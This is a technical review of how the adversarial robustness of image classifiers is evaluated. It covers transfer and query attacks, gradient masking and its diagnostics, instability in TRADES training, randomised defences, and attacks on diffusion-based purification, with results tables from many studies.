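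Zheng and colleagues' transfer results for defended models agree with those of the two other studies. Among six ImageNet models, the best surrogate for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 under one attack was an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B, not an undefended ResNet-50. They attribute this to spatial frequency, or how finely a pattern varies across the image. Adversarially trained models respond mainly to frequencies that undefended models largely ignore, so perturbations built on one type of model disturb the wrong patterns for the other.

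Query attacks did far better on defended models in the BlackboxBench tests than in the RobustBlack experiments. Two label-only random-search attacks, RayS and SFA, succeeded on more than 70% of images under every defence tested, even though the attacks were targeted. The success rate of MCG, a hybrid attack that uses scores, was only 10% to 15% lower than on an undefended ResNet-50. BlackboxBench allowed 100,000 queries per image and a perturbation of 0.03, or about 7.7/255, while RobustBlack allowed at most a few thousand queries and roughly half that perturbation. The defended models also differed, and one in the BlackboxBench tests had been trained against perturbations of only 1/255.

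Attacks with the same access to a model can also produce very different results. In the label-only setting, where RayS had a high success rate, two older attacks, OPT and Sign-OPT, often failed on every image. Adversarial training mainly lowered success rates, with little increase in the number of queries, while adding random noise to the input mainly increased the number of queries attacks needed.

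### Models that resist only limited attackers

A model can have no white-box robustness and still be hard to fool with black-box attacks. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) trains classifiers to resist an attacker who can download any public model and use it for a transfer attack, but cannot train a surrogate or query the target repeatedly. The method generates adversarial examples on three or four public models and trains the new classifier to label them correctly. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, it never attacks the classifier it is training.

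Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef with 24 public surrogate models and 11 attacks, and reported its accuracy under the most damaging combination of surrogate and attack. On ImageNet, PubDef kept about 62% accuracy, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model of the same architecture. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 78.6% against 63.0%. Under white-box PGD, however, its accuracy fell to 0%, so the adversarially trained model ranks clearly higher by white-box accuracy despite being less accurate against these transfer attacks.

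Undefended models show a milder version of the same split. Zheng and colleagues found that none of 12 undefended ImageNet networks could withstand a white-box attack, so a white-box ranking would place them equal. But query attacks tended to need more queries per success against newer architectures, such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers, than against ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

Anyone using a black-box result to choose a model therefore has to check whether the tested attacker resembles the one they expect. Suya and colleagues classify black-box attackers by whether they can query the target before submitting the final input, what the target returns, and the quantity and quality of their relevant data. The classification treats access to pretrained models as a further resource. PubDef's 62% is for an attacker with public models and no repeated queries. That figure would no longer apply if the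 service began to return scores and allow thousands of queries per image. If the weights leaked, the relevant figure would be 0%.

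## Why gradient attacks miss adversarial examples

In the 2020 AutoAttack tests, some networks kept more than twice as much accuracy under cross-entropy Auto-PGD as under targeted Auto-PGD or the black-box Square Attack, even though white-box access should make an attack stronger. The usual cause is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget but the model's gradients don't lead an attack to them. Masking raises the attack's estimate of robust accuracy without changing the robust accuracy itself.

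*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, all accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Attacks adapted to these seven reduced the accuracy of six to between 0% and 9%, and of the seventh to 55%. Some of the defences made gradients vanish or explode, and others shattered them, meaning that the gradients were missing or wrong. Randomised defences had stochastic gradients, which change from one run to the next.

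### Vanishing gradients

A model can lose its cross-entropy gradient simply by having large scores. Take two classes, with scores z₁ for the correct class and z₂ for the wrong one, and let m = z₁ − z₂ be the correct class's lead. The model gives the wrong class the probability q = 1 / (1 + eᵐ), and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is q (∇z₂ − ∇z₁). Now multiply both scores by a positive number α. Robust accuracy stays the same, but the gradient becomes

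[ α / (1 + e^(αm)) ] · (∇z₂ − ∇z₁)

The numerator grows in proportion to α and the denominator grows exponentially. The table shows the result for scores of 3 and 1.

| α | Scores | Probability of the wrong class | Weight on (∇z₂ − ∇z₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 30, 10 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 300, 100 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁵ |

With exact arithmetic this would make no difference to an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. But networks usually run in single precision, which can't represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵. At α = 100 the computer stores the gradient as zero, the sign of zero is zero, and PGD stays where it started. Rounding already distorts the gradient at α = 10. Single precision can't distinguish 1 − 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ from 1, so in a standard implementation the correct class's gradient drops out of the sum, and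 the attack tries only to raise the wrong class's score, not also to lower the correct class's.

Croce and Hein found this failure on a CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon and colleagues. At a budget of 0.031, accuracy was 79.67% under cross-entropy Auto-PGD and 41.16% under the targeted DLR version. When they compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, all using the cross-entropy loss, accuracy was exactly 78.94% under all seven attacks. The attacks probably agreed because they never moved from their random starting points. With the Carlini-Wagner loss, the same six versions of PGD reduced accuracy to between 40.21% and 42.30%.

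To confirm the cause, Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran PGD with the cross-entropy loss on 1,000 images. Without the division, almost every gradient entry was zero. Dividing the scores alone made PGD's robustness estimate far more accurate. The test takes little compute, and because the division never changes the predicted label, the original model also misclassifies every adversarial example the test finds.

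The choice of loss also clearly caused the attack to fail on Pang and colleagues' network, which kept 89.48% accuracy under cross-entropy Auto-PGD although its robust accuracy is zero. With the Carlini-Wagner loss, every version of PGD reduced accuracy to 1.88% or less. It is less certain whether the gradient vanished. Croce and Hein published no rescaling test for this network, and its accuracy under cross-entropy PGD varied slightly with the step size, so at least some of the gradients were not zero.

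Gradients can also vanish inside the model, before they reach the pixels. Some defences clean up the image in a long loop before classifying it, and computing the gradient means multiplying through every pass of the loop. If each pass halves the gradient, 100 passes shrink it by a factor of about 10³⁰. The gradient can also explode, for example if each pass doubles it. Athalye and colleagues avoid the loop by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged, so the attack can take its gradients from the classifier alone.

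### Shattered gradients

A defence from Xiao and colleagues keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. When a small change to the image alters which activations are largest, the network's scores jump. The gradient gives the slope between jumps but no information about the jumps themselves.

Suppose that each time a pixel value rises by 0.005, the correct class's lead climbs by 0.05 and then drops by 0.25 at a jump. The lead falls by a net 0.20 each time, so a lead of 1 turns negative after six repeats, when the pixel value has risen by 0.03. But the slope is positive everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. An attack that follows the gradient to reduce the lead therefore lowers the pixel value and moves away from the wrong label.

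Such jumps help explain why FAB found no adversarial examples on Xiao and colleagues' network, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. They especially hinder FAB because it relies on the scores changing smoothly on the way to the nearest boundary. Square Attack compares scores at points farther apart, so it can detect the overall drop. Long steps also helped plain PGD, which lowered accuracy slightly more with steps of 2ε than with shorter ones, whichever loss it used.

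Square Attack had also missed some adversarial examples. When Croce and Hein doubled its query budget and gave it ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. AutoAttack's joint figure of 18.50% was therefore probably about ten points too high, though it was already well below the 52.4% that Xiao and colleagues had reported.

Athalye and colleagues address shattered gradients with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack computes the scores with the real model and uses a smooth substitute only for the gradients. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of a few values before classifying the image. Rounding has a zero gradient almost everywhere, but the rounded image looks much like the original. The attacker can therefore compute the classifier's gradient at the rounded image and apply it to the original, as if rounding had changed nothing. These gradients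 are inexact, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. Using the substitute for the scores as well worked much worse, and it didn't work at all against one defence.

### Losses whose terms pull unequally

An attack can perform poorly even when its gradients are non-zero and correct. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey with an accompanying testing tool, describes a problem called imbalanced gradients, in which one term of the loss outweighs another.

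The Carlini-Wagner loss has one term that rises as the correct class's score falls and another that rises with the highest wrong class's score. Suppose that, for some pixel, the first term contributes +10 to the gradient and the second contributes −1. The sum is +9, so the attack raises the pixel value. If the first term is this dominant at every pixel, an ℓ∞ attack takes the same steps it would take without the second term. This is the right choice for a very small step, because the sum measures how quickly the gap between the scores closes, but it can be the wrong choice over the whole budget. The correct class's score may stop falling after a few steps, in a part of the allowed set where no wrong class can overtake it, even though one could elsewhere in the set.

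The Margin Decomposition attack works on the terms separately to avoid this. According to Talluri, it was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

Some of Croce and Hein's results fit this explanation better than they fit vanishing gradients, although they did not measure the sizes of the loss terms. Replacing cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner loss in Auto-PGD lowered accuracy by almost 39 points on Atzmon and colleagues' network, but by only about 2.5 points, from 57.19%, on the first of two networks from Wang and Zhang. Accuracy on that Wang and Zhang network fell much further with the DLR loss, to 40.33%, and to 33.61% when the attack aimed at one wrong class at a time. Poor local maxima could produce the same pattern, and Croce and Hein conclude only that defences like Wang and Zhang's probably reshape the loss in a way that makes ordinary gradient search work badly.

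### Attacks that stop too early

Some attacks fail because of how the evaluator ran them. Ten steps of size ε/20 can move a pixel by at most half the budget, however good the gradients are. Longer runs remove that limit, but the step size still matters. The table shows the accuracy of four of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 networks under 100 steps of plain PGD at three step sizes.

| Network from | Loss | ε/10 | ε/4 | 2ε | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack |
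|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | cross-entropy | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 | 44.56 | 44.04 |
| Mustafa and colleagues | cross-entropy | 17.04 | 13.79 | 4.39 | 4.48 | 0.28 |
| Chan and colleagues | cross-entropy | 1.89 | 1.89 | 9.67 | 1.90 | 0.26 |
| Wang and Zhang, first network | DLR | 61.40 | 53.79 | 38.23 | 40.33 | 29.35 |

On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, the step size changes accuracy under attack by less than two points. On Mustafa and colleagues' network, the shortest steps leave almost four times as much accuracy as the longest, while on Chan and colleagues' network the longest steps make the weakest attack. An evaluator who tried only one step size could have badly overestimated the robustness of any of the last three networks.

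An attack can also find an adversarial example and then fail to return it. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor et al., 2021) separates failures caused by the model's loss from failures in the attack's procedure, and gives a measurable indicator and a fix for each failure it identifies. One indicator equals 1 for an image if the attack's last point doesn't fool the model but an earlier point on its path did. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, then the four most widely used Python attack libraries. AutoAttack had a related fault. When it failed on an image, it returned the original image instead of the altered one. This is a problem for transfer attacks, because an altered image that didn't fool the surrogate model might still have fooled the target.

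### Whether beating a black-box attack rules out masking

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack lowers a model's accuracy more than a gradient attack does, the gradient attack has missed adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues list this result among the warning signs of masking. Many papers also conclude the reverse, that a model is free of masking if white-box attacks lower its accuracy more than black-box attacks do.

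Gonçalves and colleagues rely partly on this reasoning in their 2026 paper on A3, a module that rescales a network's activations. They also checked that accuracy falls as PGD takes more steps, from 1 to 200, and as the budget grows from 2/255 to 64/255. A3 passed all three tests. Yet on their adversarially trained ResNet-18, accuracy was 9.7 points higher under 100-step PGD than under AutoAttack with A3, and only 3.2 points higher without it. A3 also improved accuracy under AutoAttack, but it made PGD a less reliable measure of robustness, and none of the three tests revealed this.

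Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, use the same argument for a malware detector. Gradient attacks succeeded 31.2% to 37.2% of the time, Square Attack 24.3% and the label-only HopSkipJump 18.7%. They conclude that the robustness is not a product of masking. But their defence rounds the input features more coarsely when the detector's confidence is low, and elsewhere in the paper they attribute its resistance to the Carlini-Wagner attack to "gradient disruption" from this rounding, which fits the description of masking. Their adapted attack, which used BPDA, succeeded 31.5% of the time, less often than the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack at 37.2%, so it may have been weaker than it could have been.

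A white-box attack can beat Square Attack and still miss many adversarial examples. The first Wang and Zhang network had 59.09% accuracy under cross-entropy Auto-PGD and 64.22% under Square Attack, but only 29.35% under all four attacks together. Both individual estimates were therefore at least 29 points too high, and the white-box figure was close to the 58.6% that Wang and Zhang had originally reported. A stricter test that requires every white-box attack to beat Square Attack also fails to detect the problem in this network. The same mistake occurs with a network from Kim and Wang, which had 56.64% accuracy under cross-entropy Auto-PGD, 61.30% under Square Attack and 34.22% under all four.

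The reason is easy to see in symbols. Let W be the white-box estimate, B the black-box estimate and R the robust accuracy. The test raises an alarm only when B < W, which is the same as

B − R < W − R

Comparing a white-box attack with a black-box attack can reveal an error in the white-box estimate only if the black-box estimate has a smaller error. A weak black-box attack therefore makes this test easier to pass. On an ensemble of three networks from an earlier paper by Pang and colleagues, Square Attack left 88.55% accuracy although the robust accuracy was zero, so a white-box estimate could have been wrong by 88 points without the test detecting it.

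Croce and Hein's results for 25 CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255 give a rough check of this test. On seven networks, cross-entropy Auto-PGD left accuracy at least ten points higher than the full ensemble did. Comparing Auto-PGD with Square Attack would have flagged five of these, missing the two just described, and none of the other 18. An alarm is therefore strong evidence that the gradient attack is missing adversarial examples, while a pass is much weaker evidence that it isn't.

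Even a justified alarm doesn't always mean a large error. On an MNIST network from Zhang and colleagues, Square Attack left 93.97% accuracy and cross-entropy Auto-PGD left 95.32%, so the test raises an alarm. But the network's robust accuracy is proven to be at least 93.32%, so the Auto-PGD estimate was at most two points too high.

Evaluators can make the comparison more sensitive by choosing a better black-box attack. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and considered the exact choice of gradient-free method relatively unimportant. Any such attack gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but some give much tighter bounds than others. On the PGD-trained model that Dong and colleagues tested, NATTACK nearly matched the white-box iterative attack, while SPSA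 left accuracy almost 13 points higher. NATTACK could therefore have exposed a ten-point error in the white-box result that SPSA would have missed.

Comparing attacks image by image gives better evidence about gradient masking than comparing accuracies alone, because one attack could do better on many images and still do worse on average. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Alayrac et al., 2019) ran SPSA with 8,192 samples per step for 40 steps and plotted its final loss on each image against PGD's. The two attacks usually reached similar losses, and SPSA rarely did better. PGD left 61.1% accuracy and SPSA left 64.9%. These results ruled out severe masking, but PGD's estimate was still inaccurate, since AutoAttack later reduced accuracy to 56.03% on what is probably the same network.

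### Tests that don't need a second attack

Athalye and colleagues list four more warning signs besides a black-box attack that wins:

- a single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images;
- random sampling, with 100,000 or more points per image, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none;
- a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

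Each sign contradicts something that must be true of a working attack. With no limit on the perturbation, for example, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of another class, so any failure must come from a flaw in the attack. Athalye and colleagues caution that the signs may not cover every case of masking. An attack can also show none of them and still stop at a loss well below the maximum.

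The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) repeats advice for making random sampling more efficient, which is to start with random points far from the original image and, after each success, sample only at smaller distances. If this search finds an adversarial example within the perturbation budget for an image that the gradient attack had counted as robust, the gradient attack needs to be improved.

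Carlini and colleagues turned this kind of advice into a checklist in 2019, but called its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expected some completely ineffective defences to satisfy every item, and noted that some of the strongest defences of the time, including Mądry and colleagues', did not. Croce and Hein found in 2020 that researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could still evaluate their defences poorly.

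In all of these tests, nobody knows how many adversarial examples the attack should have found. Zimmermann and colleagues avoid this problem in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). For each test image, they turn the defended network into a two-class classifier built so that at least one allowed change is certain to flip the label. They then run the original attack on the modified classifier. The attack passes if it finds an adversarial example for at least 95% of the images.

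One published evaluation scored 0.04, meaning its attack failed on 96% of the images where it could have succeeded. The attack had used 20 PGD steps and had not properly frozen some of the network's layers. With those layers frozen and 75 steps, it scored 1.0. Some weak evaluations also passed the test, and a planted adversarial example may be easier to find than those of the real defence. Other attacks failed the test but still broke the defence, since even a poor attack can find enough adversarial examples to refute a claim of robustness. A low score therefore undermines a claim that a defence is robust, but not a finding that an attack broke it.

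### Masking in TRADES training

Masking also appears in TRADES, a widely trusted training method. Its loss is the ordinary loss on clean images plus a penalty, weighted by β, for giving different outputs on a clean image and its attacked version. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained the same small network on CIFAR-100 several times, changing only the random seed. Some runs were normal and others had masked gradients. The table compares one run of each kind at a budget of 8/255. The PGD figures come from validation images and the others from test images.

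| Run | Clean | 10-step PGD | Cross-entropy Auto-PGD | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 23.93 | 21.67 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 19.24 | 19.20 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

The unstable run looks better than the regular run on clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD, but it has about half the regular run's accuracy under AutoAttack. Developers often choose which network to keep by its accuracy under a short PGD attack, so they would tend to select the masked one.

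Li and colleagues called a run unstable if the network's accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. They did ten runs for each combination of β and batch size (the number of images the network sees before each update), all with a learning rate of 0.1, and counted the unstable ones.

| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
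| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate also helped. With β at 3 and a batch size of 128, cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the number of runs with masking from ten to zero. Masking was rarer on CIFAR-10, where it affected one of six runs with β at 1 and none with higher values. The original TRADES network for CIFAR-10 shows no sign of masking in Croce and Hein's tests, where its accuracy under cross-entropy Auto-PGD was only about two points higher than under all four attacks together. The counts could still be too low, because Li and colleagues' criterion again compares PGD with a black-box attack, Square Attack, and misses any run on which both greatly overestimate robustness.

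One explanation is that the network learns to defeat the attack used in training. That attack alters images to make the network's outputs on the clean and altered versions differ, and the training penalty pushes those outputs back together. The network can reduce the penalty by becoming robust or by making the attack's gradients useless. In one unstable run, accuracy on attacked training images briefly rose above accuracy on clean ones, which should not happen if the attack works at all. The gradient of the penalty term spiked when the instability began, while the gradient of the ordinary loss stayed fairly steady.

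To detect masking during training, Li and colleagues measure how far the attack is from converging, with a quantity called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For an ℓ∞ attack that ends with the change δ, where the gradient of the loss is g, it is

FOSC = ε (|g₁| + |g₂| + …) − (δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + …)

The first part is the most any allowed change could add to the loss if the loss were linear with gradient g, and the second is what δ would add. Suppose there are two pixels, a budget of 0.03 and a gradient of (2, −1). A change of (0.03, 0.01) gives 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04, so the attack has room to improve. A change of (0.03, −0.03) gives 0.09 − 0.09 = 0, so the attack has converged. In the unstable run that Li and colleagues plot, FOSC rose sharply while accuracy under PGD barely changed. The gradient's direction also became less consistent from one attack step to the next.

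Some runs recovered on their own after a difficult batch of images caused a large update to the network. Li and colleagues imitate this by adding random noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch (one pass through the training data) whenever FOSC exceeds a threshold. They also discard any version of the network saved while FOSC is above that threshold. With the same seeds that had produced unstable runs, average accuracy fell from 27.63% to 24.50% under PGD and rose from 12.92% to 19.99% under AutoAttack, almost the same as in regular runs.

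However, FOSC equals zero both when the attack has converged and when the gradient is zero, so a network like Atzmon and colleagues', on which PGD can't move at all, would get a perfect score. Talluri's AUTO-ART tool uses FOSC to screen models before running attacks that take more compute, and Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged had masked gradients. That percentage excludes any models with masked gradients that the screening missed, so evaluators also need to count the gradient entries that are exactly zero.

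## Randomised and purifying defences

Some defences add random noise to the image or the network each time the classifier runs, so the same image can get the right label on one run and a wrong label on the next. Most attacks are designed for classifiers without this randomness. They count an image as adversarial after one misclassification, and they compare the scores from two queries as if any difference came from the change in the image. Randomness can therefore mask gradients and misdirect black-box searches. An attacked image also no longer has a single predicted label, so robust accuracy needs a new definition.

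### Robust accuracy when the label can change

*DiffAttack* describes each classification by a random model as a Bernoulli variable, which works like the toss of a biased coin (*DiffAttack* (2023)). Let p be the probability that one run gives the correct label to an altered image. The attacker looks for the allowed change with the lowest p, and evaluators turn that lowest value into a score in one of three ways:

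- average over runs: the image scores p;
- worst run: the image counts as robust only if all n runs are correct, which has probability pⁿ;
- majority vote: the model runs k times and gives the most common label, and the image counts as robust if that label is correct.

The choice can affect which of two models looks better. Suppose that under the worst allowed change, model A labels each image correctly on 80% of runs, while model B is deterministic and labels 75% of the images correctly.

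| Model | Average over runs | All of 10 runs correct | Majority of 11 runs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10.7% | 98.8% |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Model A scores higher on average and under majority voting, but far lower if the attacker needs only one success in ten attempts. This worst-run score is appropriate when the attacker can resubmit the same image. Majority voting changes the defence itself, because the model's owner has to run the model k times for every answer.

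Evaluators also have to separate the runs that guide the attack from the runs that score it. An attack that checks the label once after each of 100 steps and stops at the first mistake will almost certainly be counted as a success, even on an image that the defence labels correctly in 90% of runs. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents that read web pages, avoids this error by scoring each attacked page on fresh noise. With Gaussian noise added to shopping pages, accuracy was 39.6% against an attacker who didn't know about the defence and 12.1% against an adaptive attack. Both figures are rough because the test used only 60 pages, but their 95% intervals don't overlap.

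### How noise misleads black-box attacks

Square Attack keeps a random change if it shrinks the correct class's lead. Suppose a proposed square would shrink the lead by 0.02, but noise shifts each measurement by about 0.2 (one standard deviation). Comparing one query with the square and one without it then gives the right answer only 53% of the time. Averaging 20 queries for each image raises this to 62%, and reaching 90% takes about 330 queries for each. One lucky measurement can also hinder the rest of the search, because the attack will then reject real improvements that don't beat it.

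NES and SPSA, which estimate gradients from the difference in score between two nearby points, have a similar problem. The true difference is small, and dividing the measured difference by the distance between the points magnifies the noise.

Dong and colleagues included one randomised model among their CIFAR-10 defences, random self-ensemble (RSE), which injects noise into the network and averages the predictions. The table compares its accuracy with that of the PGD-trained model at a budget of 8/255. For white-box attacks on defences with random gradients, Dong and colleagues used an expected gradient.

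| Attack | RSE | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 87.3 |
| Basic iterative method (white-box) | 23.5 | 48.3 |
| DeepFool (white-box) | 35.9 | 56.5 |
| NES | 79.7 | 65.5 |
| SPSA | 78.7 | 61.1 |
| NATTACK | 48.6 | 48.6 |

The PGD-trained model is about 25 points ahead under the white-box iterative attack and 14 points behind under NES. Dong and colleagues attribute RSE's resistance to its random predictions, which make the estimated gradients useless. To fool RSE, NES needed a median change of 0.293, more than nine times the budget, while the iterative attack needed 0.018.

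The two models rank equally under NATTACK, so even the choice of score-based attack affects the comparison. NATTACK may be less sensitive to noise because it doesn't estimate the gradient at a single point. RSE's accuracy under NATTACK was still about twice its accuracy under the white-box attack.

Noise can also undo adversarial examples that an attack has already found. FAB is especially vulnerable because its minimum-norm examples lie very close to the decision boundary, so Croce and Hein excluded it from their tests on three randomised models. They did use it on JEM-10, another randomised classifier, where accuracy was 63.07% under FAB and 11.69% under Auto-PGD.

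Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, measured the effect on ordinary models by attacking each one and adding uniform random noise to the resulting images before classifying them. On a TRADES network, the noise raised accuracy from 53.56% to 69.33% for images from FAB and from 59.45% to 67.79% for images from Square Attack, which usually stops as soon as it succeeds. For PGD, which keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, accuracy rose only from 55.83% to 56.03%. An evaluation using only FAB would therefore have shown a gain of almost 16 points, but the noise made almost no difference when an image counted as robust only if all nine attacks failed (53.06% without noise and 53.02% with it).

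### Averaging gradients over random draws

A white-box attacker can counter randomness by computing the gradient several times at the same image and averaging the results. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). If zₙ stands for the random numbers in the nth run, the averaged gradient is

g = (1/N) · [ ∇L(x, z₁) + ∇L(x, z₂) + … + ∇L(x, z_N) ]

The attack then uses g in an ordinary PGD step. The typical error in g shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Each step needs N forward and N backward passes, so a 100-step attack with 20 draws per step takes 2,000 of each, compared with 100 against a deterministic model.

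Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack in this way for randomised models, which leaderboards such as RobustBench leave out. They averaged 20 gradients at each Auto-PGD step and ran the attack with both the cross-entropy and the untargeted DLR loss. They also changed Square Attack to accept a proposal only if it helped on average over 20 forward passes. This took so much more computation that they reduced the number of proposals from 5,000 to 1,000. The table shows accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, with the joint figures averaged over five runs.

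| Model | Cross-entropy Auto-PGD | DLR Auto-PGD | Square Attack | Joint | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| En5RN, a noisy ensemble | 48.81 | 49.37 | 78.61 | 45.56 | 51.48 |
| Masking and reconstruction, with adversarial training | 30.1 | 31.9 | – | 26.3 | 52.8 |
| Masking and reconstruction alone | 21.5 | 24.3 | – | 18.2 | 40.8 |
| JEM-10 | 11.69 | 15.88 | 79.32 | 9.92 | 47.6 |

In all nine combinations of model and budget tested, the joint figure was below the original paper's, and in seven it was more than ten points below. Cross-entropy was the best loss each time, although it had been less reliable on deterministic models. Square Attack left En5RN with about 30 points more accuracy than cross-entropy Auto-PGD did. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, that gap is typically less than ten points. Averaging 20 queries was evidently not enough to make the search effective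 within 1,000 proposals.

Croce and Hein attacked a nearly deterministic version of JEM-10 instead of averaging, then reused the resulting images on JEM-10 itself. This worked because the random component had little effect.

### Diffusion purification

A purifying defence cleans each image with a generative model and then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The best-known example is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built on a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure first adds noise to the input x:

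x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

A diffusion-based purifying defence adds noise to the input image, then runs a diffusion model to remove it, in about 100 steps for a CIFAR-10 image. The noise is meant to mask the attacker's perturbation, and the model fills in natural-looking detail as it removes the noise. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much destroys the features that identify the object. Both the added noise and the removal steps are random.

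Diffusion-based purification is hard to attack with gradients because each gradient has to pass through the whole chain of denoising steps. Storing every intermediate result takes too much memory, so early evaluations used shortcuts such as BPDA, which computes gradients as if purification had left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that this shortcut works for JPEG compression and simple blurring because they change a clean image very little, but not for diffusion models, which make larger, structured changes.

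Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with other purifiers under BPDA with averaging and reported 81.40% accuracy for DiffPure. To compare it with adversarial training, they ran AutoAttack with gradients from the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing the intermediate results. DiffPure's accuracy under this attack was 70.64%, more than five points above the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture that used no extra data.

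The adjoint method is exact in theory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced it with a surrogate process, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The shorter chain fits in memory, so the attack can compute its gradient directly. Under PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.84%. GDMP, a purifier that uses the original image to guide denoising, had an accuracy of 24.06%, compared with 75.59% under BPDA.

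The table lists the estimates for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The results in the last two rows are for a larger classifier than the other results from Kassis and colleagues, whose work is described below.

| Source | Attack and gradient | An image counts as fooled if | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA | one run is wrong | 81.40 |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint method, 20 draws | one run is wrong | 70.64 |
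| Lee and Kim | PGD, surrogate process, 20 draws | one run is wrong | 46.84 |
| *ADBM* | PGD, full gradient, many draws | one run is wrong | 45.83 |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, full gradient, 128 draws | one run is wrong | 48.05 |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, full gradient, 10 draws | any of 20 final runs is wrong | 30.86 |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, full gradient, 10 draws | any of 10 runs at any attack step is wrong | 17.19 |
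| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, full gradient, 10 draws | the majority of 10 runs is wrong | 39.45 |

Better gradients explain the fall from 81.40% to about 46%. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, and its estimate is a point below Lee and Kim's. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) measured 48.05% on 256 images, which is consistent with the other two estimates because its standard error is about three points. The three teams used different attacks and different ways of computing gradients, so their agreement is fairly good evidence about accuracy on a single run. These estimates also reverse the original comparison with adversarial training, because the network that DiffPure had beaten by five points had 65.24% accuracy under AutoAttack.

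The lower figures of 30.86% and 17.19% mostly reflect stricter definitions of success. Kassis and colleagues took the strictest definition from *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which argued that testing a single purification ignores an attacker's chance to resubmit the image. The attack runs for up to 100 steps and tests ten purifications at each, so an image can face 1,000 purifications. Even if only one purification in a thousand led to a mistake, there would be a 63% chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 attempts. Part of the fall to 17.19% may therefore come from the number of attempts rather than the perturbation. Kassis and colleagues give a clean accuracy of 89.06% for comparison, but that figure appears to allow only ten attempts. Purifying unaltered images 1,000 times each would show the effect of repetition alone.

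Kassis and colleagues found coding errors in earlier attacks, which recalculated the denoising steps at slightly different times from the original run or mixed the results of long and short steps. When they reran two of these attacks with corrected gradients under the same worst-run rule, accuracy fell from 33.79% to 15.63% under DiffAttack and from 22.66% to 10.16% under DiffHammer.

The largest correction was for MimicDiffusion, which generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its original evaluation reported 92.67% accuracy but left out the gradient through the guidance, which is the only way the input affects the result. When that gradient was included and each image was purified 128 times, accuracy fell to 2.73% on the worst run and 25.78% under majority voting.

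It is less clear how many draws an attack needs. Kassis and colleagues repeatedly computed the averaged gradient for one CIFAR-10 image and measured how much the results differed. The differences shrank as the number of draws increased, up to about 64, whereas earlier attacks typically used 10 to 20. With 64 draws, a 100-step attack on DiffPure runs the denoising network about 640,000 times per image, not counting backward passes.

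Wang and colleagues argue that some purifications are much easier to fool than others, and that averaging the gradients of all of them hides the useful ones. Their attack therefore concentrates on the vulnerable purifications. When Kassis and colleagues corrected its gradients, however, it beat plain averaging on DiffPure by only three images out of 256 under majority voting. It did worse on GDMP, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.8% for plain averaging.

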